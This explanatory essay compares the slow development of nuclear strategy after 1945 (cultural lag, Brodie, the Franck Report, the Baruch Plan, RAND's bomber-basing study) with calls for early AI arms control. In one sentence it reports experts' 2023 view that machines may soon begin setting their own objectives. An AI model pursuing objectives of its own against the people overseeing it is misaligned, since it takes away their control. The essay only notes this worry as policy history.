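# Nuclear strategy after the bomb: did understanding come too late, and will it for AI?

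## What does it mean to say that nuclear strategy came late?

Nuclear strategy is the study of how governments make threats with nuclear weapons, how they might use them, and how they keep others from using them. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Strategists worked out most of what is now taught as the basics of the subject between about 1954 and 1961, and several of the treaties and safety devices came later. Writers on technology often cite this delay as proof that human understanding lags behind human power. Since 2023, some have used it to argue about how soon people need to think through artificial intelligence.

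The weapons changed several times during this period. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) dates the discovery of nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, to 1938, when the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann achieved it in Berlin. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted from August 1945 to August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. In 1952 the United States exploded the first hydrogen device, which gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms. Hydrogen bombs can release the energy of millions of tons of TNT, compared with thousands for the first fission bombs. In 1957 the Soviet Union flew the first intercontinental missile. Such missiles take about half an hour to reach the other superpower, while bombers took hours.

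Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening the attacker with costs greater than any gain. Owning the weapons does not settle the matter. Kissinger and Allison (2023), in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, point out that the threat must also be credible, so the victim needs the will to respond as well as the means. (Henry Kissinger had been US secretary of state; Graham Allison is a political scientist at Harvard.)

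A first strike is a nuclear attack that aims to destroy the other side's weapons before it can use them. A country that keeps all its bombers on a handful of airfields, which an enemy can reach without warning, may invite such an attack even if its arsenal is enormous. It lacks second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate devastatingly after a first strike. That ability depends on what would survive the attack.

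Arms control is cooperation between adversaries, by treaty or tacitly, to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. It differs from disarmament in that the two sides can keep their weapons. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union kept their missiles but limited their missile defences, partly so that neither would feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. Much of this thinking came from RAND, a research organisation in Santa Monica that grew out of work for the US Air Force after the Second World War.

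### The complaint that power had outrun wisdom

The complaint that societies adapt too late to new technology is older than the bomb. In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn turned it into an academic theory, which he called "cultural lag". He argued that tools, machines and materials usually change first, and that the laws, customs and policies fitted to them no longer suit them until they change too. His main example was industrial accidents. The common law of negligence had worked tolerably when workers used hand tools and injuries were few, but it worked badly once factory machinery was crippling workers in great numbers, and American states were slow to replace it with compensation laws. Ogburn noted that ignorance could not explain the delay, because Germany had run a compensation scheme since 1884.

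Ogburn turned to nuclear energy in a 1946 article, "Sociology and the Atom". The Society for the History of Technology's memorial essay *William Fielding Ogburn* places it among the writings in which he argued deductively where data were scanty and allowed himself some bold speculation.

Albert Einstein's version is much better known. In May 1946 he telegraphed several hundred prominent Americans that the power of the atom "has changed everything save our modes of thinking", according to the New York Times' *Atomic Education Urged by Einstein* (1946). The telegram, whose other signatories included the physicists Hans Bethe and Leo Szilard, asked for $200,000 for a public campaign by the new Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which Einstein chaired. For Einstein, the new thinking meant creating a supranational organisation that would make it impossible for any country to wage war. He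 described this as the only way out in an essay from early 1946, quoted in Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein’s Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*.

The other famous phrase came from General Omar Bradley, then Chief of Staff of the US Army. In his *Armistice Day Address*, Bradley (1948) told the Boston Chamber of Commerce on 10 November that they lived in a world of "nuclear giants and ethical infants". He complained that there were too many scientists and too few men of God. The Spectator (1948) reprinted the passage three weeks later and observed that people had said something like this rather often before, though not always with the same authority.

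Neither Einstein nor Bradley is good evidence that *strategic theory* came late, since Einstein was calling for a world authority and Bradley for more conscience. If the US government had had a finished theory of secure retaliation in 1946, Einstein would still have objected, perhaps more strongly, because the theory would have offered a way of living with national arsenals. Bradley's speech is even evidence against the claim. A few lines before the phrase "ethical infants", he warned that atomic war gives the advantage to aggression and surprise, and that Americans might lull themselves to sleep behind a stockpile. The army's senior general had therefore stated in 1948, though not analysed, the problem that RAND took up in the 1950s.

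Ogburn's phrase still caught on. In October 1950 The Harvard Crimson (1950) described two experts disagreeing in print about how soon somebody could build a hydrogen-cobalt bomb able to kill everyone. The student newspaper called it a good example of cultural lag that neither had asked whether humans were smart enough to prevent the bomb's use. Sociologists were already losing patience with the idea. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a thesis on the idea's history, finds that critics had long attacked it as subjective and that atomic power revived it only briefly. Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, rejects the hypothesis as scientifically and theoretically unsound, partly because it assumes that culture is a single integrated whole and that change is progress.

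The most important objection for nuclear weapons comes from Briggle and Mitcham. Their paper *Cultural Lag* argues that adjusting to a technology is a series of decisions about what kind of society people want, rather than a process of "catching up". Calling a response late therefore requires already knowing which response was right. A strategist who thinks secure retaliation was the right adjustment can say it arrived in the 1950s, but someone who shared Einstein's view would say that the right adjustment has never arrived and that the strategists of the 1950s were working on a different problem.

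### The version about AI

Kissinger and Allison describe what they call a "conceptual arsenal": the distinction between first and second strikes, the requirements for reliable retaliation, the spreading of weapons across submarines, bombers and land-based missiles, and the electronic locks that stop anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. Arms control developed over decades, and they argue that AI moves too fast for negotiations that long, so restraints must come before states build AI into their security and before machines begin to set their own objectives. In 2023, some experts thought machines were likely to begin doing so within five years. Kissinger and Allison call for a systematic study of AI's long-range implications, a national commission, and direct talks between the American and Chinese leaders.

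In *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now*, the consultant Anja Manuel (2023) puts the delay at almost two decades. The United States proposed in 1946 that the United Nations control nuclear resources, but Washington and Moscow did not agree to the Limited Test Ban Treaty until 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Manuel does not think the early efforts were wasted, since officials who meet repeatedly learn what the other side is assuming. She wants talks on military AI to begin even if agreement is far off.

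Allison returned to the subject in 2024 in a calmer mood. For a decade after Hiroshima, writes Allison, in *The National Insecurity of AI*, the smartest scientists and strategists in the world struggled with what the bomb meant. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war who had helped win the Second World War, proposed sharing the American monopoly with Stalin's Soviet Union and with Britain. In 1955 Einstein, Bertrand Russell and other eminent signatories called on governments to abolish war. Today's thinkers about AI are confused, Allison concludes, but no more so than their predecessors. And those predecessors' world came through: no war between great powers, no nuclear weapon used in war since 1945, and nine nuclear states where President Kennedy had predicted 25 to 30. Allison puts this down to good fortune as well as good statecraft. He accepts that understanding was slow, then, and draws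 encouragement from the outcome. (He also treats proposals for international control as signs of confusion. Their supporters would say that the thinking was clear and that governments refused it.)

Ferguson, writing in June 2026, is much more alarmed. He thinks the world desperately needs someone of Kissinger's breadth to write an equivalent of *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957) on AI and global security. Kissinger's book argued that nobody would believe a threat of all-out nuclear war because it carried such a risk of catastrophe. Ferguson compares the present to the years from August 1945 to August 1949, though he admits the analogy is imperfect. American companies have models that are very capable of breaking into computer systems, China does not yet have equally capable ones, and Beijing has reason to fear what Washington will do with the lead. He wants the two countries to move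 straight to an arms control agreement.

The dates in Ferguson's own account fit poorly with his request for a book. Kissinger published five years before the Cuban missile crisis, and the crisis still happened. Ferguson also explains that the two sides reached no agreement to limit their strategic forces until the 1970s because the Soviets were unwilling to discuss limits until they had caught up. That delay was political, and it isn't obvious that earlier writing in America would have shortened it.

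### Three dates and a starting point

"Late" can refer to any of three dates. The *first statement* is when somebody first set the idea out. The *worked-out analysis* is when somebody developed it far enough to guide choices, with the conditions spelled out and the alternatives compared. *Adoption* is when governments acted on it. These dates can be far apart. In Ogburn's example of accident laws, a working model existed in Germany decades before most American workers had any such protection. Manuel's two decades run from a proposal to a treaty, so they measure the wait for adoption, and we can learn little from them about how long the thinking took.

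The field's history is usually divided into periods on the basis of the same distinction. In *Deterrence Theory Revisited*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1979) divided deterrence theory into three waves. The first came right after Hiroshima, when Bernard Brodie and a few other scholars set out some of the bomb's main implications. The second came in the late 1950s and produced the theory that most people now mean when they speak of deterrence. The third was under way in the 1970s, when scholars studied historical cases to see when and how deterrence fails. They concluded that the earlier theorists had put too much weight on commitments and too little on how much each side cared about the issue in dispute.

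The claim that nuclear strategy came late is mostly about the roughly ten years between the first wave and the second. How empty those years look depends partly on how the waves are defined. *United States Deterrence Policy*, by Cooley, Cooley and colleagues, defines five waves by era and leaves no gap between the first (1945 to 1955) and the second (1955 to 1972). It credits game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, with shaping thought as early as the first era. But if understanding a theory includes checking it against evidence, Jervis's third wave implies that the wait was closer to thirty years than ten.

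One also has to choose a starting date. Ogburn admitted that this was the hard part of measuring any lag, because one can usually find the year in which a policy changed, but the year in which it *should* have changed is a matter of argument. For nuclear weapons, the starting date depends on the problem. An American bomber parked on its airfield in 1947 was in no danger from a Soviet atomic bomb, because there were none. The vulnerability of bombers to nuclear attack became a problem in August 1949 at the earliest, and really only once the Soviet Union had enough bombs, and aircraft with the range to deliver them. The table measures from four possible starting dates to the beginning and end of the main period of analysis.

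| Starting point | Problem it made pressing | Years to 1954 | Years to 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 1945 | What the bomb means for war in general | 9 | 16 |
| Soviet bomb, 1949 | Whether American bombers would survive a surprise attack | 5 | 12 |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1952 | Weapons up to a thousand times more powerful | 2 | 9 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Attack with half an hour's warning or less | 3 years early | 4 |

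The strategists look slow when measured from Hiroshima, though some of them were ahead of the problem when measured from the missile. Those who believe strategy lagged can fairly reply that nobody in 1945 needed a Soviet test to work out that other countries would one day have the bomb. Kissinger and Allison note that whether the United States could keep its monopoly was an open question for Truman's advisers from the start. Air bases and bomber fleets take years to build, so analysis that begins on the day a danger becomes real is too late to influence the forces that must meet it. On this view, the proper test is whether the analysis came in time for the decisions that depended on it.

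### The argument in premises

None of these writers sets the argument out formally. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. The worked-out analysis of nuclear strategy came years after the weapons it concerned.
2. The delay was dangerous: for some years it made nuclear war more likely than it needed to be.
3. AI resembles nuclear weapons in the respects that produced the delay and made it dangerous.
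4. So the analysis that AI requires will also come dangerously late, unless people do something deliberate to bring it forward.

The first premise is about dates, and whether it holds depends on which idea, which of the three dates and which starting point one picks. The second is about cause and effect. There is little doubt that the period was dangerous (Allison reports that Kennedy put the risk of nuclear war over Cuba at between one in three and even). But to show that the danger came from the delay, one would have to show that an analysis somebody could have produced earlier would have reached the people in charge and changed what they did.

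The proponents are cautious about the third premise. Kissinger and Allison call the differences between AI and nuclear weapons at least as significant as the similarities, and Allison, writing alone, calls them more salient. Governments invented and owned nuclear weapons, while private companies build AI. Inspectors can count warheads, but an AI model is software, and outsiders can hardly observe its deployment. The argument can still hold despite these differences, but only if whatever made nuclear analysis slow also applies to AI, so its proponents need to explain what that was. If the main cause was that the Soviet Union had no bomb until 1949, the delay is weak evidence that people are slow in general. If it was that few people have the training or the standing to think about a new weapon before an emergency, the lesson for AI is much stronger.

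With the "unless" in the conclusion, the claim of a lag also can't be tested as it stands. Its defenders can say that somebody heeded the warning if useful analysis of AI appears early, and that they were right if it appears late. To make the claim testable, they would have to name a particular piece of analysis and the decision it has to precede.

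## What was understood before and just after Hiroshima?

A good deal of writing from 1944 to 1946 is evidence against the first premise, that the analysis came years after the weapons. By the end of 1946 a small number of physicists and scholars, some of them writing before Hiroshima, had argued that the American monopoly would be short and that nobody could defend a city against atomic bombs. They had also argued that fear of an attack could provoke one, and that a country's safety would depend on weapons able to survive the first blow.

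### Warnings before the bomb

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, was the earliest to see how a nuclear chain reaction could work. In London in 1933, he realized that if an element released two neutrons (uncharged particles from the atom's nucleus) for each one it absorbed, the reaction would multiply and give off enormous energy. He applied for a British patent in 1934 and had the Patent Office keep it secret. The historian of physics Spencer Weart writes that Szilard alone had been concentrating on these problems for over five years.

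Szilard did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction, though, and the patent is less prophetic than its reputation suggests. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who writes the blog Restricted Data, says it doesn't describe a bomb, or really a reactor. In its main example, reactions alternate between carbon and beryllium, and each sets off only one more, so the process never grows. The example also requires neutrons that travel in bound pairs, which nobody had observed. Szilard did describe a multiplying reaction in beryllium, but each step would have consumed more energy than it released. Wellerstein thinks it was reasonable to ignore these ideas in 1934. But once Hahn and Strassmann had split uranium, Szilard had a head start, because he had spent years on a question that other physicists were only beginning to ask.

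Katja Grace investigated whether the head start made anyone safer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wanted to know if the case held lessons for advanced AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) gives her main conclusions, with a warning that nobody had separately vetted them. The patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention. Szilard persuaded a number of physicists to withhold sensitive results, but that effort mostly collapsed in 1939, after experiments in New York and Paris had shown that uranium gives off about two neutrons for each one it absorbs. Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused to withhold his results, according to *Leo Szilard*, published by the US energy department's information office (OSTI). Grace concludes that his publication led several governments to start work on weapons. She thinks Szilard probably slowed the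 German project on balance, though it fell far behind for other reasons anyway. The letter to Roosevelt that Einstein signed in 1939 led to a committee on uranium, but the committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme.

Szilard foresaw a great deal, although he changed rather little as a result. His predictions in the 1930s were mostly about physics. People did not seriously consider the strategic question of what would happen once rival states both had the bomb until the bomb was nearly certain to work.

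In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Britain and the United States to tell Stalin about the bomb project before they had a finished weapon. He expected the Soviet Union to build a bomb too, and he thought trust would be much harder to create afterwards. His meeting with Churchill in May went badly, but Roosevelt seemed sympathetic when they met in August. In September Churchill and Roosevelt met at Hyde Park and agreed to keep the project secret, although Soviet spies had already told Moscow about it. They also asked for inquiries into Bohr's activities in case he leaked anything to the Russians.

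Officials heard the same forecast from their own side. Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum discussed with the President*, told Harry Truman on 25 April 1945, thirteen days into his presidency, that the United States would almost certainly not remain the only country able to build the weapon. Szilard gave his own memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, before the first test in New Mexico. A scientists' magazine reprinted it in 1947 beside Szilard's open letter to Stalin, and its editors wrote that the memorandum had forecast the difficulties of the day.

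The Franck Report went furthest. A committee of seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard, wrote it in June 1945. They thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start (the Soviet Union took four). They warned that a larger stock of bombs would not protect the United States from a sudden attack, and that fear of being outgunned might tempt a rival to strike first. They recommended showing the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island, because they thought a surprise attack on Japan would ruin the chance of an agreement to control the bomb. A panel of four senior physicists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, then advised the government that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. The United States bombed Hiroshima eight weeks after the report's date.

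None of these people had a theory of deterrence, but their forecast was right, and they had identified one way a war might start. The governments concerned had received their arguments and decided otherwise.

### Brodie's argument

After Hiroshima, the forecast that the secret of the bomb could not be kept was widely known. By October 1945, the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr (1945) treated it as a plain fact in *The Atomic Issue*, pointing out that scientists had known the underlying principles for decades. People disagreed instead about whether the bomb favoured the aggressor.

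Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, thought the atomic bomb favored the attacker. In *Atomic Weapons* (1946), a talk he gave to the American Philosophical Society on 16 November 1945, he called atomic bombs weapons of aggression, surprise and terror. The economist Jacob Viner disagreed at the same symposium. In *The Implications of the Atomic Bomb for International Relations*, he noted the universal agreement that striking first gives an advantage, but doubted it because countries would not keep all their atomic weapons in one place. If the victim can still hit back, the attacker loses its own cities a few hours or days later.

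Bernard Brodie, a 35-year-old Yale professor who worked on naval strategy, turned this point into a defence policy. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb* (2013), he switched from studying sea power to studying the bomb within days of Hiroshima. His paper "The Atomic Bomb and American Security" came out that autumn, and he expanded it into two chapters of *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), a book by five Yale scholars.

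He starts from the area that a bomb destroys. The Hiroshima bomb flattened about four square miles, and Oppenheimer said that the Nagasaki bomb would have destroyed ten if there had been that much to destroy. New York covered 365 square miles, but an attacker would not have to destroy all of it. Ten well-placed bombs would stop the city from functioning, and no city in the world would require many more.

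No defence could protect a city from atomic attack, because it would have to stop every bomb. On 28 August 1944, the defenders of England had their best day of the campaign against German flying bombs, shooting down 97 of 101. The other four reached London, and with atomic warheads they would have been a catastrophe.

Distance gave little protection either. A bomber with ordinary explosives had to carry a heavy load and come home to fly again. Brodie estimated that this cut its useful range to less than a quarter of the distance it could fly in a straight line. A single atomic bomb did so much damage that an air force could accept losing the plane and send it on a one-way flight. In November 1945 an American B-29 flew about 8,200 miles nonstop from Guam to Washington. Brodie concluded that the great powers could already reach one another's cities from their own territory.

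Having more bombs than the enemy would matter less than having more ships or tanks had mattered. The United States had 92 cities with 100,000 people or more, and once an attacker had destroyed those, further bombs would achieve less and less. If 2,000 bombs are enough to wreck either country's economy, it makes little difference that one side has 2,000 and the other 6,000.

Brodie expected other countries to be producing bombs in quantity within five to ten years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, had said in December 1945 that this was a problem for "our grandchildren". Once other countries had bombs in quantity, Brodie argued, only the hope of escaping retaliation could make an atomic attack worthwhile. In *Implications for Military Policy* (Brodie, 1946), the second of the two chapters, he wrote that the first and most vital step was to guarantee that the United States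 could retaliate in kind. He wrote that the military establishment had existed to win wars, but that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them".

The guarantee did not have to be absolute. One can write his reasoning as an inequality. If G is what the attacker hopes to gain, L what retaliation would cost it, and p the chance it sees of retaliation, then an attack pays only if

G > p × L.

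Brodie argued that the damage from atomic retaliation had become so large that even a modest chance of it would deter an attacker. But if the attacker could bring that chance close to zero, the size of the damage would no longer matter, so he told his readers to look for every situation in which the fear of retaliation would be lowest and eliminate it. He wanted the retaliatory force spread over many large reservations, with its bombs and aircraft hidden and underground wherever possible. It should have its own communications and not depend on the cities for supplies. He added that a fleet at sea, which an enemy cannot plot on a map, would give an aggressor another reason to hesitate.

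This describes second-strike capability without using the term, and it is hard to call a first statement of the idea late when it came about six months after Hiroshima. In *The Development of Nuclear Strategy* (1978), Brodie said that any reflective observer in 1946 would have found these points more or less self-evident.

Brodie's analysis was incomplete. He did not compare ways of protecting the force, estimate their cost, or work out how many bombers would survive a given attack, and he said he hoped to provoke a more rigorous and better-informed study. He doubted that the armed forces had begun to think the problem through. General H. H. Arnold, the commander of the army's air forces, still measured air power by how fast it could expand after war broke out, although an atomic war might leave no time to expand. The army's leadership had access to the argument. A surviving copy of the book's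 draft, dated February 1946, is stamped as the property of General Dwight Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff. The stamp shows that the draft reached him, but not that he acted on it.

The book's introduction also contains an early and often overlooked argument about arms control. Frederick Dunn, the director of the Yale institute, pointed out that a treaty abolishing the bomb would become more tempting to break the better it worked, because a country that secretly made a few bombs in a world without them would have a monopoly. Dunn proposed reducing the gain from cheating, partly through inspection and partly by letting states keep the means to retaliate, so that deterrence would help support the agreement.

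### What Brodie got wrong, and who disagreed

Krepon (2014), in *Brodie at the Beginning*, considers nobody more prescient about the nuclear future, while admitting that Brodie made some incorrect predictions. The most important concerned the size of bombs. The radius that a bomb destroys grows only with the cube root of its energy, so

radius ∝ energy^(1/3), and area ∝ energy^(2/3).

A bomb with a thousand times the energy destroys only a hundred times the area. Brodie calculated that destroying everything within ten miles would take a bomb about 600 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and he judged such an increase unlikely "either soon or later". The hydrogen device the United States tested in 1952 released about 700 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Brodie's physics was sound, but he didn't know that physicists in the bomb project had been studying fusion since 1942,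 because that work was secret.

Brodie also expected bombs to remain so scarce for fifteen or twenty years that nobody would waste them on anything but cities. By 1961 the United States had more than 20,000 nuclear weapons. This mistake damaged his argument more than the first, since an attacker with bombs to spare can aim them at the other side's bombers. Brodie considered an attack on the retaliatory force, but he pictured troops landing to seize the launching sites, because thousands of tons of ordinary bombs had failed to knock out the German sites in the war. He also gave almost no thought to accidents. In case Washington had been destroyed, he wanted the commander of the retaliatory force to be free to act alone as soon as he had established that atomic bombs were hitting the country. A commander who was mistaken about that could start a nuclear war.

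William Borden, a bomber pilot who had gone on to law school at Yale, was much less confident than Brodie that mutual fear would prevent another war. In *There Will Be No Time* (1946), he argued that a sensible attacker would strike the enemy's atomic forces first and leave the cities until later, because whichever side disarmed the other could then dictate terms. He expected the next war to be a fast duel between bases. He had identified in outline the danger that RAND's study of bomber bases measured in the 1950s.

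The British physicist P. M. S. Blackett, by contrast, argued in *Military and Political Consequences of Atomic Energy* (1948) that Brodie and most Americans overrated the bomb. Blackett had helped found operational research, the scientific study of military operations, during the war, and he based his argument on the record of the bombing of Germany. The Allies had dropped well over a million tons of explosives without breaking German production until late in the war, and it would have taken several hundred atomic bombs to do comparable damage. He concluded that for some years atomic bombing alone would not be decisive against a country as large as the Soviet Union.

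For the late 1940s Blackett was probably closer to the truth than Brodie, because the United States did not have several hundred bombs. Hydrogen weapons and mass production then made his argument out of date and Borden's more urgent. So the early writers disagreed about how many bombs there would be and what an attacker would aim them at, the same questions that later analysts had to settle. Better reasoning in 1946 could not have settled either question without numbers that were secret or did not exist yet.

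### The attempt at international control

While Brodie was writing, the US government was working on a plan to put the bomb under international control. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946 is named after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power authority in Tennessee. Oppenheimer supplied much of the thinking for the group that wrote it. Because the plants that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, inspectors visiting national plants would always be guessing at the owner's intentions. The group proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant itself. Any country found operating such a plant would then be in breach, whatever its motives. The authority would also scatter its plants around the world, so that a government that seized the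 ones on its soil would gain no decisive lead and other countries would have time to react.

The group's analysis was impressive. They had considered how a system of control might break down, and designed theirs so that a breakdown would be visible early and would not let the cheating side win. The scheme also required a great deal of trust. Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the episode notes that it relied on openness and cooperation, without immediate punishment, so the United States and the Soviet Union would have had to work together.

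Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that it had come to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005, Carnegie Endowment). Baruch had added penalties for violators that no country could veto, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate proposed banning the bomb and destroying existing stocks first, then establishing controls. The commission approved the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet support the vote had no effect, and the talks continued without producing an agreement.

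Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International control of powerful technology*, conclude from the years 1944 to 1951 that radical schemes can win wide support, but that this support may be "tenuous and cynical". They also found that policymaking looked more like muddling through than grand strategy. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* names two conditions that let proposals this extreme become official policy, a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of rupture in world politics. Both were present in 1946, and they were enough for the plan for international control to be proposed.

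This failure came from a disagreement between the two governments about who should give up what first, not from a lag in understanding. Each had a reason that the other could understand. The Americans did not want to surrender the bomb in return for a promise. The Soviets were already building their own bomb, and did not want foreign inspectors in their country while only the Americans had one. Dunn had described the difficulty in February, four months before Baruch spoke: no state would limit itself on the others' word alone. More theory would not have changed that. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), concludes that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if Roosevelt had taken Bohr's advice.

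Understanding may have mattered in one respect, because an official who believed Groves that the monopoly would last a generation had less reason to make concessions than one who believed the Franck Report. How far this belief shaped Baruch's terms is uncertain. If it did shape them, the problem was that officials chose the wrong forecast when a better one was available.

### The quiet years

Much less of this kind of writing appeared between about 1947 and 1952. The evidence for this lull comes more from impressions in histories and memoirs than from measurement, and there were exceptions, such as Blackett's book. Some of what military men published was odd. The War Department's *The Effects of the Atomic Bomb on National Security* (1947) said the bomb was too expensive and too limited in its uses to be the ultimate atomic weapon, and that radioactive particles, which could contaminate water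 supplies and industrial areas without an explosion, were more promising. People have offered four explanations for the lull, some better supported than others.

Secrecy is the best documented explanation, at least as a handicap. Brodie had to write without knowing how much the bomb weighed, how much material it contained or how fast bombs were being produced. He supposed for the sake of argument that there might have been twenty bombs in August 1945, and quoted a press report for the daily output of uranium. In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which made almost everything about the design and production of the weapons secret. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that secrecy is likely to play an important, "and perhaps harmful", role in such cases. The "perhaps" is justified, because although we know that secrecy deprived outsiders of facts they needed and caused some of Brodie's errors,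 it is conjecture that secrecy made them stop writing. Brodie's chapters show how much a person could do with a newspaper and the government's published report on the project.

The American stockpile was also small. Figures the government later released show nine bombs in mid-1946, thirteen a year later and about fifty in 1948. When Lilienthal, by then the head of the new Atomic Energy Commission, told Truman in April 1947 how few there were, the president was visibly shocked. With so few bombs, an officer planning a war could reasonably treat them as an addition to ordinary bombing. The small stockpile may explain why people inside the government felt no urgency, but it cannot explain why professors lost interest, because the number was a closely guarded secret.

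The American monopoly is a more natural explanation for both groups. In his 1978 retrospect, Brodie called these years a "period of grace" in which the United States did not have to worry about nuclear attack. That is true, but its effect on the writers is an inference. The timing fits, since RAND began its study of bomber bases in 1951, two years after the Soviet test. But the writers of 1945 and 1946 are evidence against this explanation, because they worked under the same monopoly and spent most of their pages on what would happen when it ended.

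The remaining explanation is the shortage of people. Dunn wrote in 1946 that after some early fanciful speculation most political analysts had fallen into "a discreet silence", because their ordinary tools had not worked on the problem. Brodie recalled that few other civilians were interested in military strategy at the time. He also maintained that civilians produced virtually all the basic ideas about nuclear weapons and the armed services merely chose among them, though as a civilian strategist he had a stake in that claim. Still, if the field consisted of perhaps a dozen people, losing a few would weaken it badly. Viner went back to economics, and Borden joined the staff of the congressional committee that oversaw atomic energy. In his 1949 article "Strategy as a Science", Brodie complained that soldiers had nothing like the systematic methods economists used to compare choices. Two years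 later he joined RAND, where economists were already at work.

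## How did RAND discover that deterrence could fail?

Brodie had left open how many American bombers would survive an attack. Between 1951 and 1953, a small team at RAND calculated this for the bomber force the Air Force planned to have in 1956. They found that the Soviet Union could destroy most of it on the ground with a modest share of the bombs it would probably have by then. From then on, analysts could test whether a particular force on particular airfields would be able to retaliate.

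### RAND and its method

General Arnold set up Project RAND (short for "research and development") in October 1945, within two months of Hiroshima, so that the air force could keep some of its wartime scientists. RAND started inside the Douglas Aircraft Company and became an independent non-profit corporation in 1948. According to a RAND brochure about the partnership, the Air Force gave RAND's staff wide access to its operations, technology, intelligence and plans, so they had facts that Brodie had lacked at Yale.

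RAND's main method was systems analysis, which compares whole military systems by cost and performance under assumed enemy action. Wartime operational research, Blackett's field, had mostly involved finding better ways to use existing equipment. A systems analyst compares forces that nobody has built yet, including their bases, crews, fuel and defences. The analyst either fixes a job and looks for the cheapest way to do it, or fixes a budget and looks for the force that does most with it. The result depends on how the analyst defines the job and which costs they include.

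In 1950 the mathematician Edwin Paxson finished a large study of which bomber the Air Force should buy next. His team compared a great many combinations of aircraft and bombs by how much damage they would do to Soviet targets for the money. A slow turboprop came out best, because it was cheap enough to send in such numbers that Soviet defences could not shoot them all down. The study had two serious flaws that more computing would not have fixed. Paxson measured cost in dollars, so the lives of the crews hardly counted. The Air Force's leaders, many of them pilots, wanted fast jets and rejected the result. Paxson had also compared American bombers flying against Soviet defences without asking what Soviet bombers might do to the American ones before they took off.

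### Where should the bombers be?

In 1951 the Air Force's headquarters staff asked RAND for help choosing bases for the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which would carry out any nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. RAND assigned the job to Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician who had recently joined, and he worked on it with Fred Hoffman, Henry Rowen and R. J. Lutz.

The full report, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (R-266), by Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, came out in April 1954. It traces the trouble to the range of the B-47, the jet that would make up most of the force. The B-47 could fly about 1,750 nautical miles to a target and return without refuelling, but even the closest American bases were 3,300 nautical miles from the main Soviet industrial targets. The Air Force therefore planned to keep most of its 1,600 or so B-47s on about 30 bases in the United States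 in peacetime. When war broke out, it would send nearly all those fit for combat overseas to fight from about 70 bases in places such as Britain and French Morocco.

There were good reasons for this plan. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952) wrote in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location* that a force based overseas might fly more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given period as the same force flying from home. They noted that the Air Force gave such considerations great weight. In a long campaign with ordinary explosives, this advantage might have been enough to justify the plan.

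The team compared four ways of basing the bombers:

- moving them in wartime to overseas bases close to the Soviet Union;
- moving them to overseas bases further back;
- keeping them in the United States and refuelling them in the air from tankers;
- keeping them in the United States and landing them briefly at overseas bases to refuel.

RAND's analysts judged each plan by four distances: from the base to its targets, to good places to enter Soviet airspace, to its source of supplies in the United States, and to the bases from which Soviet bombers could attack it. A base close to its targets saves fuel and tankers, but it is close to the enemy. Earlier planners had worked on the first three. Adding the fourth meant planning for a war in which both sides bombed each other's airfields.

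The team assumed that in 1956 the Soviet Union would have about 400 bombs of 100 kilotons each (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT), though they thought the true figure might be half or double that. They expected it to have about 1,000 medium bombers, mostly the Tu-4, a copy of the American B-29. Without refuelling, a Tu-4 could reach the United States only on a one-way flight. They also assumed that the Soviet Union would strike first.

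If the Soviet Union aimed 120 bombs at SAC, a surprise attack on the American bases could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers in the planned force. With enough warning for the planes to take off, the loss would fall below 20 per cent, but many of the bases were too near the edge of the radar network to get that warning.

The bombers that survived would then fly to bases where they were in even more danger. The first B-47s to reach an overseas base might wait as long as three days before their first strike. Many of these bases would have at most 45 minutes' warning of a high-altitude attack and at most 15 minutes' warning of a low one. If crews took off whenever an unidentified aircraft appeared, they would never get their planes ready to attack. The team estimated an 85 per cent chance that bombers would be on an overseas base when Soviet aircraft crossed the radar line. A single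 40-kiloton bomb would destroy or seriously damage at least 80 per cent of the exposed aircraft on most bases.

### What each plan would cost

To compare the plans fairly, the team gave each the same job, destroying a set of Soviet industrial targets with B-47s while under attack. They calculated how many bombers each plan would need, including spares to replace those lost on the ground, and what the whole force would cost over three years. They improved the defences of the overseas bases before comparing the plans, so the comparison makes the Air Force's original plan look better than it was.

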